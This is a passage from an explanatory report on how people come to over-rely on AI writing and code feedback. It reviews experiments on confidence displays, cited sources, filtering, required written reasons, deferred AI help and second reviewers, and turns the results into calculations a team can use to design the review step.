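In a simulated trivia task, far more people relied on an answer when it came with "pretty certain" than with "pretty sure", though the two phrases mean almost the same thing. The task used no real model output, so people had little to go on except the phrase. A reviser who can see the criticism and her own draft would probably react less strongly to such phrasing.

Welzel and Vincent describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. The effect depended on the phrasing. To be useful, a hedge has to appear mainly on wrong answers, because a tool that hedges everything will only make people more cautious.

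Steyvers and colleagues tested what happens when hedges match the model's actual confidence. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only about 0.6 (a d′ of roughly 0.3). The models' own confidence had an AUC of 0.75 or more (a d′ of about 1), so it contained useful information about mistakes that the wording didn't convey. In a second experiment, each explanation began with a low, medium or high expression of confidence, and people adjusted their estimates accordingly. When the researchers analyzed only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This analysis simulates a tool whose hedges match its confidence, but no participant used such a tool.

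The same experiment showed that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at judging it. If feedback opens with "I'm not sure" and continues for three fluent paragraphs, its length may therefore offset some of the warning.

Highlighting the doubtful part of an answer shows people where to look. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertainty reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers, as would happen if they had simply become more cautious. In another experiment they cite, colour-coding the text by how factual it was made answers easier to verify. Highlighting the code most likely to need editing helped programmers work faster. If a comment on an essay combines a sound point with a doubtful reference, highlighting the reference lets the student check it and keep the rest, which a single score for the whole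 comment doesn't.

### When the reviser has nothing to add

A confidence figure may not improve people's final answers, even when it is well calibrated and they read it correctly. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After giving their own prediction, some saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. They switched to the AI's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch less often when it was below 60%. These were the right responses, but their final predictions were no more accurate than those of people who saw no confidence figure.

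The reason was probably that the participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. When the AI's confidence was low, the participants were unsure too, and replacing its answer with their own left them with a worse one. Some participants knew the person's marital status, which the AI didn't have, but this made no measurable difference. It was only a small advantage, because the AI was almost as accurate without it (83%) as with it (84%). Zhang and colleagues report switching by confidence level, not by whether the AI was right, so d′ can't be calculated.

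Later studies let us compare people and AI on cases where a display should make people doubt the AI, or where people overruled it.

| Study | Cases compared | AI correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Questions on which people rejected the AI's answer | 39% | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | Questions on which the AI was least confident | 37.7% | 28.4% |
| Jain and colleagues | Sentences on which the AI was least confident | 60.5% | 71.3% (majority vote) |

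People improved on the AI's judgments only in the last study. Jain and colleagues had a Gemini-based system and crowdworkers fact-check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The system was right 87.7% of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged only the 280 sentences on which the system was least confident.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about, along with a short explanation of each answer. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the AI's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

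Someone revising her own draft can often check the AI's feedback more easily than these participants could. If a comment that she never defined a term is marked as low-confidence, she can look for the definition. But she may have no way to judge a low-confidence comment that her theory is out of date.

### Explanations and sources

Suppose the AI wrongly tells the student that her loop runs one step too far. It could add a plausible but false explanation, that `range(1, n+1)` includes n+1, which would give her another claim to believe but no way to check it. Quoting the line about the end value in Python's documentation would let her check the claim and see the mistake.

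Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI. Some answers were right and others wrong, and each came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates.

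| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

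The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the negative values don't mean that people prefer false answers in general. Participants also gave no first answer, so some of those who "accepted" an answer would have given it anyway. The differences between rows are more informative than the absolute values.

The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. A commercial tool may cite pages that don't exist or don't support its claim, as the flawed feedback in Tao's experiment did. Several of Kim and colleagues' participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, so fake sources could easily mislead revisers. A tool should at least confirm that each page exists and contains the quoted passage.

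Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim, which would remove the need to click.

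Explanations sometimes contradicted themselves, which helped people notice that an answer was wrong. This happened in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, and people accepted 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. But mistakes won't always be this visible. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found that people checking facts relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. They concluded that explanations may not be a reliable replacement for reading the retrieved passages.

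Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were 49.8% accurate after seeing the AI's prediction and 48.8% accurate after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence rose.

The results of the DeepMind experiments are consistent with Kim's. Jain and colleagues compared ten versions of an assistant on the sentences the AI was least confident about. Versions that showed the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence led people to over-rely on it. A version that showed only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this version, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%. If people judged the same 280 sentences as before, their own accuracy on those sentences must have risen from 71% to about 85%.

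As the fact-checkers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them and the versions with verdicts made them worse. A school or company that tests a display during the first week should therefore test it again a few months later.

### Whether the display makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and others (2023), as summarised by Welzel and Vincent, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier or more worthwhile, which could account for these results.

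By the earlier rule, a check is worthwhile when k < q(1 − v)h. A quoted source lowers k, the effort of checking, and may raise q, the share of invalid suggestions that a check exposes. A fluent explanation may do neither, but it can raise the reviser's estimate of v, the chance that the suggestion is valid. If that estimate rises from 90% to 98%, a check will seem worth only a fifth as much to her, even if the suggestion is wrong.

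Most of the evidence fits this account. In Zhang's second experiment, coloured bars showed how much each attribute had contributed to the AI's prediction of a person's income. The bars gave participants no easy way to check the prediction and improved neither trust nor accuracy. The experiment had only nine participants, though, so it could have missed a real effect. In Kim's experiment, adding an explanation to a bare answer cut the share of people who were likely to ask a follow-up question from about 70% to 28%, and the fall was almost as large for wrong answers as for right ones. The account also explains why evidence stopped helping practised fact-checkers, who had probably learned to find it quickly themselves.

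It may also explain why the model's arguments helped people tell true answers from false ones in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Those questions were mostly about physics, probability and logic, where a reader can find a faulty step without looking anything up.

In Kim's experiment, when the AI's answer was wrong, people who were given sources but didn't open them were still correct slightly more often than people who had no sources (24.2% against 19.5%). Easier checking can't explain that difference unless they learned something from the links themselves. The mere presence of sources may have prompted them to think harder, or the people who skipped the links may have been surer of their own knowledge.

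### General warnings

Many AI tools carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Because the notice is the same for every suggestion, it can't help a reviser tell which ones are wrong. At best, it prompts her to check a suggestion when she otherwise wouldn't have.

There isn't much evidence that a warning notice makes students less likely to accept incorrect AI suggestions. Tao's students saw such a notice and still accepted 65% of the incorrect suggestions, but the study had no comparison group without the notice, so we can't tell whether it had some effect. In the Tokyo experiment, the warning led students to ask for more hints but not to work more carefully.

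A warning about a particular kind of suggestion should be more useful than a general one. Bai and Hu's students noticed that Pigai was much more reliable on some kinds of error than on others. If a team's records show a similar pattern, the team can display the tool's accuracy rate for each kind of error beside the comments. This is also a confidence display, but it is based on the tool's record instead of the model's estimate of its own reliability.

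### Withholding doubtful suggestions

A tool can also hide suggestions below a set confidence level, which works whether or not the reviser reads the AI's confidence, reasons or sources. But this also hides some real faults, just as reducing the number of bugs CriticGPT invents makes its critiques less thorough. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* estimates that a model with a typical ability to separate valid answers from errors would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

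The teacher's class had 15 valid suggestions and 5 invalid ones, an error rate of 25%. Suppose a filter keeps 7 valid suggestions and an average of 0.4 invalid ones, and students still accept 80% of the valid suggestions and 60% of the invalid ones.

| | Net effect if h = 1 | Net effect if h = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 suggestions | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| After filtering | +5.4 | +4.9 |

The filter is worth using only when invalid changes do considerably more harm than valid ones do good. Eight real faults go unmentioned either way. The filter may do more harm than this if students take a short list of comments to mean that the rest of the essay is fine.

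Jain and colleagues' results suggest that when an AI reviewer is unsure, it may be better to withhold only its verdict, show the evidence and let the person decide. For example, the reviewer could show the student that her function returns 15 for n = 5 and ask whether she intended that, instead of claiming that her loop is wrong. This approach worked for fact-checking, but nobody in these studies tried it with people revising their own drafts.

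### Choosing a display

The right display depends on how well the tool's confidence matches its accuracy and on what revisers can check. A team should find out both before changing the display.

| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Confidence doesn't separate valid from invalid suggestions | No confidence display and no filter; show the tool's record for each kind of suggestion if that varies |
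| Revisers can check a claim against something reliable | The relevant excerpt, passage or test result beside the suggestion, without a long explanation |
| Confidence separates well, and revisers know things the AI doesn't | A confidence figure with a plain meaning, such as "about 6 in 10 comments like this are right" |
| Confidence separates well, but revisers can't judge the suggestions | A filter if invalid changes are very harmful; otherwise leave the suggestions in |

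The team should then randomly give half of its revisers the new display and compare how often each group accepts valid and invalid suggestions. Suppose revisers without the display accept 80% of valid suggestions and 60% of invalid ones, which gives a d′ of 0.59.

- With the display, they accept 70% and 48%. They accept a fifth fewer invalid suggestions, which looks like success, but d′ is 0.57. The display has only made them more cautious.
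- They accept 88% and 72%. Again d′ is 0.59, so the display has only made them more willing to accept. An explanation could easily do this.
- They accept 78% and 45%. Now d′ is 0.90, and they are telling valid suggestions from invalid ones better.

Revisers who see the AI's confidence could accept more valid suggestions and fewer invalid ones just by accepting every suggestion with a high confidence figure and rejecting the rest, which a filter could do for them. The team should also compare how often revisers accept valid and invalid suggestions that have the same figure. If they accept the valid ones more often, they are adding judgement of their own.

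## Requiring justification and other steps before a suggestion is accepted

A team can require revisers to give a reason, wait, or record their own view before they accept a suggestion. Designers call such steps friction. They also call a step a cognitive forcing function if it is meant to interrupt a quick judgement and make people think. The best result so far comes from asking students for written reasons. Other kinds of friction have often made people more cautious without making them much better at judging advice.

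### Asking for a written reason

Tao and colleagues gave each student eight suggestions on a data-analysis proposal, half of them with the flaws described earlier: an invented theory, an irrelevant data source, an illogical interpretation and an unsuitable structure. In the main comparison, students were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 65 only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

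| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| d′ | 0.49 | 1.31 |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median decision time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median decision time, everyone else | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Tao and colleagues don't report d′, which measures how strongly acceptance depends on whether a suggestion is valid, so the values in the table are calculated from their pooled rates. Shown one sound and one flawed suggestion, a student with a d′ of 0.49 would pick the sound one about 64% of the time, and a student with a d′ of 1.31 would pick it about 82% of the time.

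With the requirement, acceptance of flawed suggestions fell to 41%, while acceptance of sound ones stayed at least as high as before (the rise from 81% to 86% could easily be due to chance). If students had only become more cautious, and were no better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones (d′ still at 0.49), their acceptance of sound suggestions would have fallen to about 60%. Acceptance fell for each of the four flawed suggestions, so the result doesn't depend on one that was unusually easy to catch.

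Fewer students accepted everything when they had to give reasons, but that doesn't explain most of the improvement. Among the remaining students, those who didn't have to give reasons accepted roughly 73% of sound suggestions and 49% of flawed ones, while those who did accepted roughly 83% and 30%. The d′ values are about 0.6 without the requirement and 1.5 with it. This comparison is rough because the students who remain in each group may differ, but it suggests that students who didn't accept everything also judged suggestions better when they had to give reasons.

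Nobody scored the revised proposals. The average student accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion out of four, which ought to help, but the experiment provides no evidence that the writing improved or that students learned anything.

### What students wrote

Many of the reasons students gave were poor. Those who accepted flawed suggestions most often wrote something vague, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others relied on a rule of thumb. One accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice", and several assumed that another data source must make an analysis more credible. Some repeated the AI's own argument, particularly that the unsuitable structure would improve the flow.

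Students who rejected flawed suggestions didn't always see what was wrong with them either. They did best with the illogical interpretation, identifying the faulty logic in 22 of their reasons. For the invented theory, they mentioned a factual problem in only 14. Some of those students had looked for the source, some knew enough about learning theory to doubt it, and some were unsure. In another 24 reasons, students objected that the theory contradicted the proposal or was irrelevant to it, and in 18 of those they gave no other objection.

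One student justified rejecting a suggestion by asking why anyone would propose evidence against their own side. The decision was right but the reason was bad, and the student might reject a real counterargument next time. This rejection counts as a success in the d′ of 1.31, so that figure probably overstates how well students understood the flaws. A teacher who reads the reasons can correct the misunderstanding.

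### Why the requirement may have helped

Tao and colleagues conclude that students judged better because they had to put their reasoning into words. That is plausible, but as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, their design can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the extra time it took. Being asked for reasons may also have made students suspect that something was wrong.

They argue that suspicion is not the whole explanation, because students kept accepting sound suggestions, which rules out a general distrust of the AI. But a student who suspects a flaw may also read more carefully, and that would improve her judgement of both sound and flawed suggestions. The cause matters to anyone planning to use the method all year, because suspicion would probably fade once students had seen the same box a hundred times. Tao and colleagues suggest comparing written reasons with an equally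 long writing task that doesn't involve evaluating the suggestions.

The study is also limited because it took place in one course, used ungraded work, and included an unrealistically high share of flawed suggestions. It didn't measure what students knew beforehand. If the requirement mainly helps students who already know the subject, it could widen the gap between them and other students.

Alshehri and others, whose work Tao and colleagues describe, also had students log their reasons for accepting or rejecting AI output. Students' writing became more fluent and they rated their own critical thinking higher, but the log was part of a wider teaching programme, so the log's own effect is unknown.

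### Deciding item by item

Tao's experiment gives little evidence that removing an "accept all" button is enough. A third group of students could accept everything, reject everything or accept some suggestions. In that group, 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of those who had to decide on each suggestion separately. The configuration error described earlier rules out any finer comparison with the third group.

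Breaking advice into smaller parts had a similarly limited effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, changing how often people followed the AI but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect advice. Across the whole experiment, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

Having students accept or reject each suggestion separately is still useful, though it shouldn't be expected to improve their judgement by itself. It lets a student reject one bad suggestion without losing the good ones, and it lets a teacher see which suggestions the student accepted.

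### Waiting, deciding first and asking for help

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on friction. In it, 199 people saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing something else.

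Some participants saw the advice at once, in some cases with a note about the AI's confidence. Others used one of three designs with friction:

- they saw the advice only if they clicked a button;
- they made their own choice first and could then change it;
- they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

The table shows how people did at identifying the ingredient to remove.

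| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Friction restored nearly half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice, but they were still much less accurate than people who had no AI on the same meals. For the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, people followed wrong advice 30% of the time without friction and 26% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

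Accuracy across all meals barely changed, so people with friction must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Calculated from the rounded averages, their accuracy on those meals was about 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. Treating these figures as acceptance rates gives a d′ of about 0.5 with friction and 0.2 without it. People with friction therefore seem to have judged the advice somewhat better, but they were also more cautious about accepting it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy.

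#### Whether people dislike it

Buçinca and colleagues' evidence that effective friction is unpopular is weaker than is often suggested. They say that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.72 with friction and 3.91 without it, and average willingness to use the system was 3.62 with friction and 3.78 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, though people did find the systems with friction significantly more complex.

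The claim rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. That could be because trusting people check less, whichever design they use. The three designs with friction also didn't differ significantly from one another in results or ratings, so the experiment gives no basis for choosing among them.

People probably won't enjoy the extra work of completing a required step before accepting a suggestion. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that an analysis of more than 100 studies found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. Teams can expect some complaints and attempts to get around the step.

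#### Who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues also report that friction gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking than to people who don't. When the AI was wrong, the first group's rate of fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11%, while the second group's rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the benefits will be unequal, though it is a reason to check.

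### Steps that failed

Requiring extra steps before people accept a suggestion has had no measurable benefit in some settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. One possible reason is that extra time helps only if people can use it to check the recommendation, and nobody can check a prediction of violence by looking at it for longer.

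Extra steps can also fail by making the advice harder to check. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts with the help of suggested solutions. The researchers gave some of them only part of the explanation, hoping they would work out the rest. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, people given partial explanations relied less on wrong answers than people given none, but full explanations worked better. Making the student search for the relevant line of Python's documentation may therefore be worse than showing it to her and asking what it means.

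*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people worked on logic questions and numerical estimates. Advice that implied an answer without stating it, a standing disclaimer and highlighted uncertainty each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

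Requiring extra steps could also increase automation bias. *Who Does What?* notes that some research has found this effect, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A doctor who has to dismiss dozens of alerts a day may start doing so without reading them.

### Trying the task before seeing the AI's version

People who do a task themselves before seeing AI help have something to compare it with. Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, with 97 graduate students on an online data course in 2023. The students had to write a hint that would help someone fix a faulty program without giving away the solution. One group worked alone, a second could view a hint from GPT-4 at any time, and a third wrote a hint first, then saw GPT-4's and revised their own.

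Unlike Tao's experiment, this one scored the finished work. Students who saw GPT-4's hint after writing their own produced significantly better hints than students who worked alone. About 45% of the hints from students who worked alone identified none of the program's mistakes, compared with 25% when GPT-4's hint was available throughout and 12.5% when it appeared only after students had written their own. But hint quality did not differ significantly between the two groups that saw GPT-4's hint. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the later help was better than none, but only weak evidence that delaying it made a difference.

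Writing a first version didn't protect students from bad advice. About 52% of the delayed group improved their hint, but about 39% made harmful changes, sometimes alongside improvements. One student's hint originally asked the reader to think about what a column of data represented, but the revision named the correct column. Another student deleted a valid correction, possibly because GPT-4 hadn't mentioned it. Students in both groups with AI help also struggled to find mistakes that GPT-4 had missed. Most didn't notice that a program rounded its answer when the instructions said not to.

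Only 17% of hints in the group with help throughout showed such harm. The delay may not have caused the difference, because about a fifth of the students with optional help never looked at GPT-4's hint, while everyone in the delayed group had to look at it and revise. Harm was also easier to see in the delayed group because the researchers could compare those students' hints with an earlier version.

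In the first week, the delayed group took a median of 28 minutes and the other groups each took about 11. In the second week, the delayed group took 13 minutes and the others about 10, and the difference was no longer significant. Singh and colleagues suggest that students had become more efficient or were putting in less effort. On a later test, the delayed group and the group without AI both averaged 5.7 out of 10, and the group with optional help averaged 4.8, but with only 55 students in the comparison, this difference could be due to chance.

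Someone who asks for feedback on an essay has already written a first version, so the equivalent step would be to require her to review her own draft before she sees the AI's comments. Tufano's group proposed the same order for code review, to stop developers from checking only what the AI flagged. Reviewing first is a sensible precaution against missed faults, but Singh's results suggest that revisers still need help judging the AI's comments.

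### Asking a more specific question

A specific question may be harder for a reviser to answer without thinking than "Why do you accept this?" In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people evaluated plans and drafts that an AI had written for tasks such as summarising an article. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed a step, and rated it again.

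One group chose a part of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed about the project. Another chose the most important part and said what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. Asking both questions may have been no better, or even worse. In separate interviews with 12 people, participants found the question about what would happen if the plan changed more helpful. A team that chose the question users preferred could therefore have picked the less effective one.

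The participants were judging AI-written text rather than feedback on their own writing, and each error appeared in a different task. Still, the question about assumptions is easy to adapt. The student with the loop could be asked what would have to be true of `range` for the AI's comment to be right. `range(1, n+1)` would have to include n+1, which she can check by printing the numbers.

### Interfaces that show how much a writer has borrowed

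Welzel and Vincent took a gentler approach, building an editor into which writers paste any AI text they have consulted. As writers work, bars at the side show how closely their draft matches that text in wording, structure, meaning and tone, but the editor doesn't prevent copying.

Four students tried the editor while thinking aloud. One tried to lower the bars, and another noticed that a bar jumped when she pasted something in. A third saw room to rely on the AI more. The editor seems to make people aware of how much they are borrowing, though four people are too few to show how common these reactions are.

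The bars change in the same way whether the writer adopts a good correction or a false one, and she can lower them by putting a false claim in her own words. An editor like this suits a teacher who wants students to notice how much of an essay is their own, but it doesn't help students decide which suggestions to reject.

### Training, accountability and a second reviewer

Training has a mixed record. Physicians in Pakistan did worse when given flawed advice, even after a 20-hour course on AI, and the consultants who had a short training session before using GPT-4 did no better than those without one. *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes a more successful programme from research on human advice, in which learning by observation reduced people's cognitive biases and led them to take more advice. Taking more advice would help people who reject too much of it, but it could harm students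 who already accept most of what they see.

Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which steps taken while doctors were making a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about their biases beforehand. That would make sense if the doctors had the knowledge they needed but weren't using it.

None of the experiments above made people answer to someone else for their decisions. A teacher could make students do this by marking a few of each student's reasons, chosen at random. Tao and colleagues suggest including the reasons in assessment so that students take them seriously. The mark should depend on the quality of the reasons, not on how many suggestions the student rejected, or students will learn to reject more suggestions, both good and bad.

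A second reviewer can reduce harmful changes, but much of the benefit may come from extra caution. Suppose two people each accept 80% of valid and 60% of invalid suggestions, and a change is made only if both accept it. If their mistakes are independent, the pair accepts 64% of valid suggestions and 36% of invalid ones, and d′ rises only from 0.59 to 0.72. In the teacher's class, each essay gets 15 valid and 5 invalid suggestions. If an invalid change does three times as much harm as a valid one does good, the average gain would rise from 3.0 to 4.2 points. If the harm and the good are equal, it would fall from 9.0 to 7.8.

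A second reviewer's mistakes often won't be independent of the first's, because both may find the same false comment persuasive. The second raters in the CriticGPT study may have had this problem, since they saw the AI's critique before rating. A second reviewer should judge the draft before seeing the AI's comment or the first reviewer's decision.

### Where to put the step

Before requiring justification or other steps, the team should check that revisers can recognise the mistakes when they look carefully. It can do this by asking them to review the same suggestions a second time, as described earlier. If their judgement doesn't improve, the team should provide evidence or teaching first.

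The best place to require a justification or another step is usually between reading a suggestion and accepting it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested remedies for overreliance on AI in decision-making tasks, whereas people who write with AI want to work without interruption. A writer reading feedback has already paused, so a question then should disturb her less than one that appears while she is drafting.

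The required step should apply equally to accepting and rejecting suggestions, as it did in Tao's experiment. If a hospital asks doctors to explain only why they overrode the AI, it makes it easier to follow the AI's advice even when it is wrong. Asking for reasons only when people accept may lead them to reject good suggestions.

The requirement to justify a suggestion needn't apply to every one. Suppose 8 of the 20 comments on an essay concern facts or sources, and those 8 include 4 of the 5 invalid comments. Asking for reasons on only those 8 would cover most of the invalid comments with less than half the work. For code, the team might ask for reasons only when a suggestion changes parts of the program that already pass their tests.

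### Keeping reasons from becoming routine

A reason is more likely to involve some thought if the reviser has to refer to her own work to give it. Tao and colleagues recommend telling students what to evaluate, which criteria to use and what evidence to look for. Useful questions for three common kinds of suggestion might be:

- **A reported bug:** What does your program return for this input, and what should it return?
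- **A new source:** Where did you find it, and which sentence supports the claim?
- **A missing idea:** Which passage in your draft comes closest to covering it?

The first question would have saved the student's summing function.

Justifications can be short. Tao and colleagues mention a report that instructors in Australia ask students to write 50 to 75 words about every decision on AI output. For eight suggestions, that would be 400 to 600 words, more than the average proposal in Tao's experiment (359 words). Students who have to write that much may well ask an AI to do it for them.

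A teacher can check the log for signs that reasons have become routine, such as repeated wording, very short decision times, and reasons that would fit any essay. Some of Tao's students gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for every flawed suggestion.

### What it costs and when to stop

Among Tao's students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median decision time was about 176 seconds longer when they had to give reasons, or 22 seconds per suggestion. The requirement cut acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points. The less often the tool is wrong, therefore, the more time it takes to prevent one harmful acceptance.

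| Share of suggestions that are invalid | Suggestions judged per invalid acceptance prevented | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 3 minutes |
| 25% | 17 | 6 minutes |
| 5% | 83 | 31 minutes |

These figures assume that requiring reasons works equally well when errors are rare, which nobody has tested. Half an hour is worth spending to avoid a dangerous prescription but is far too long to spend avoiding a clumsy sentence. In the teacher's class, where a quarter of the suggestions are invalid, giving reasons would take each student about 7 minutes. It would add about 3.6 points to the average essay if an invalid change does three times as much harm as a valid one does good, and about 1.2 points if the harm and good are equal.

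Before requiring reasons from everyone, the team should test the requirement on a random half of its revisers and repeat the test after a few weeks. It should drop or redesign the step if acceptance of valid suggestions falls so far that d′ is no higher than in the group that doesn't give reasons, or if most reasons have become so generic that they could apply to other suggestions. It should also drop the step when the tool has become so accurate that preventing its remaining errors no longer justifies the time spent, or when an automatic test can catch the same mistakes.

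If the step is still working, the team can remove it for some revisers and check whether their d′ changes. Revisers who still judge suggestions as well as before no longer need the step. If a reviser's d′ falls back, they were depending on it, and the team will have to keep it wherever an invalid change would be serious.
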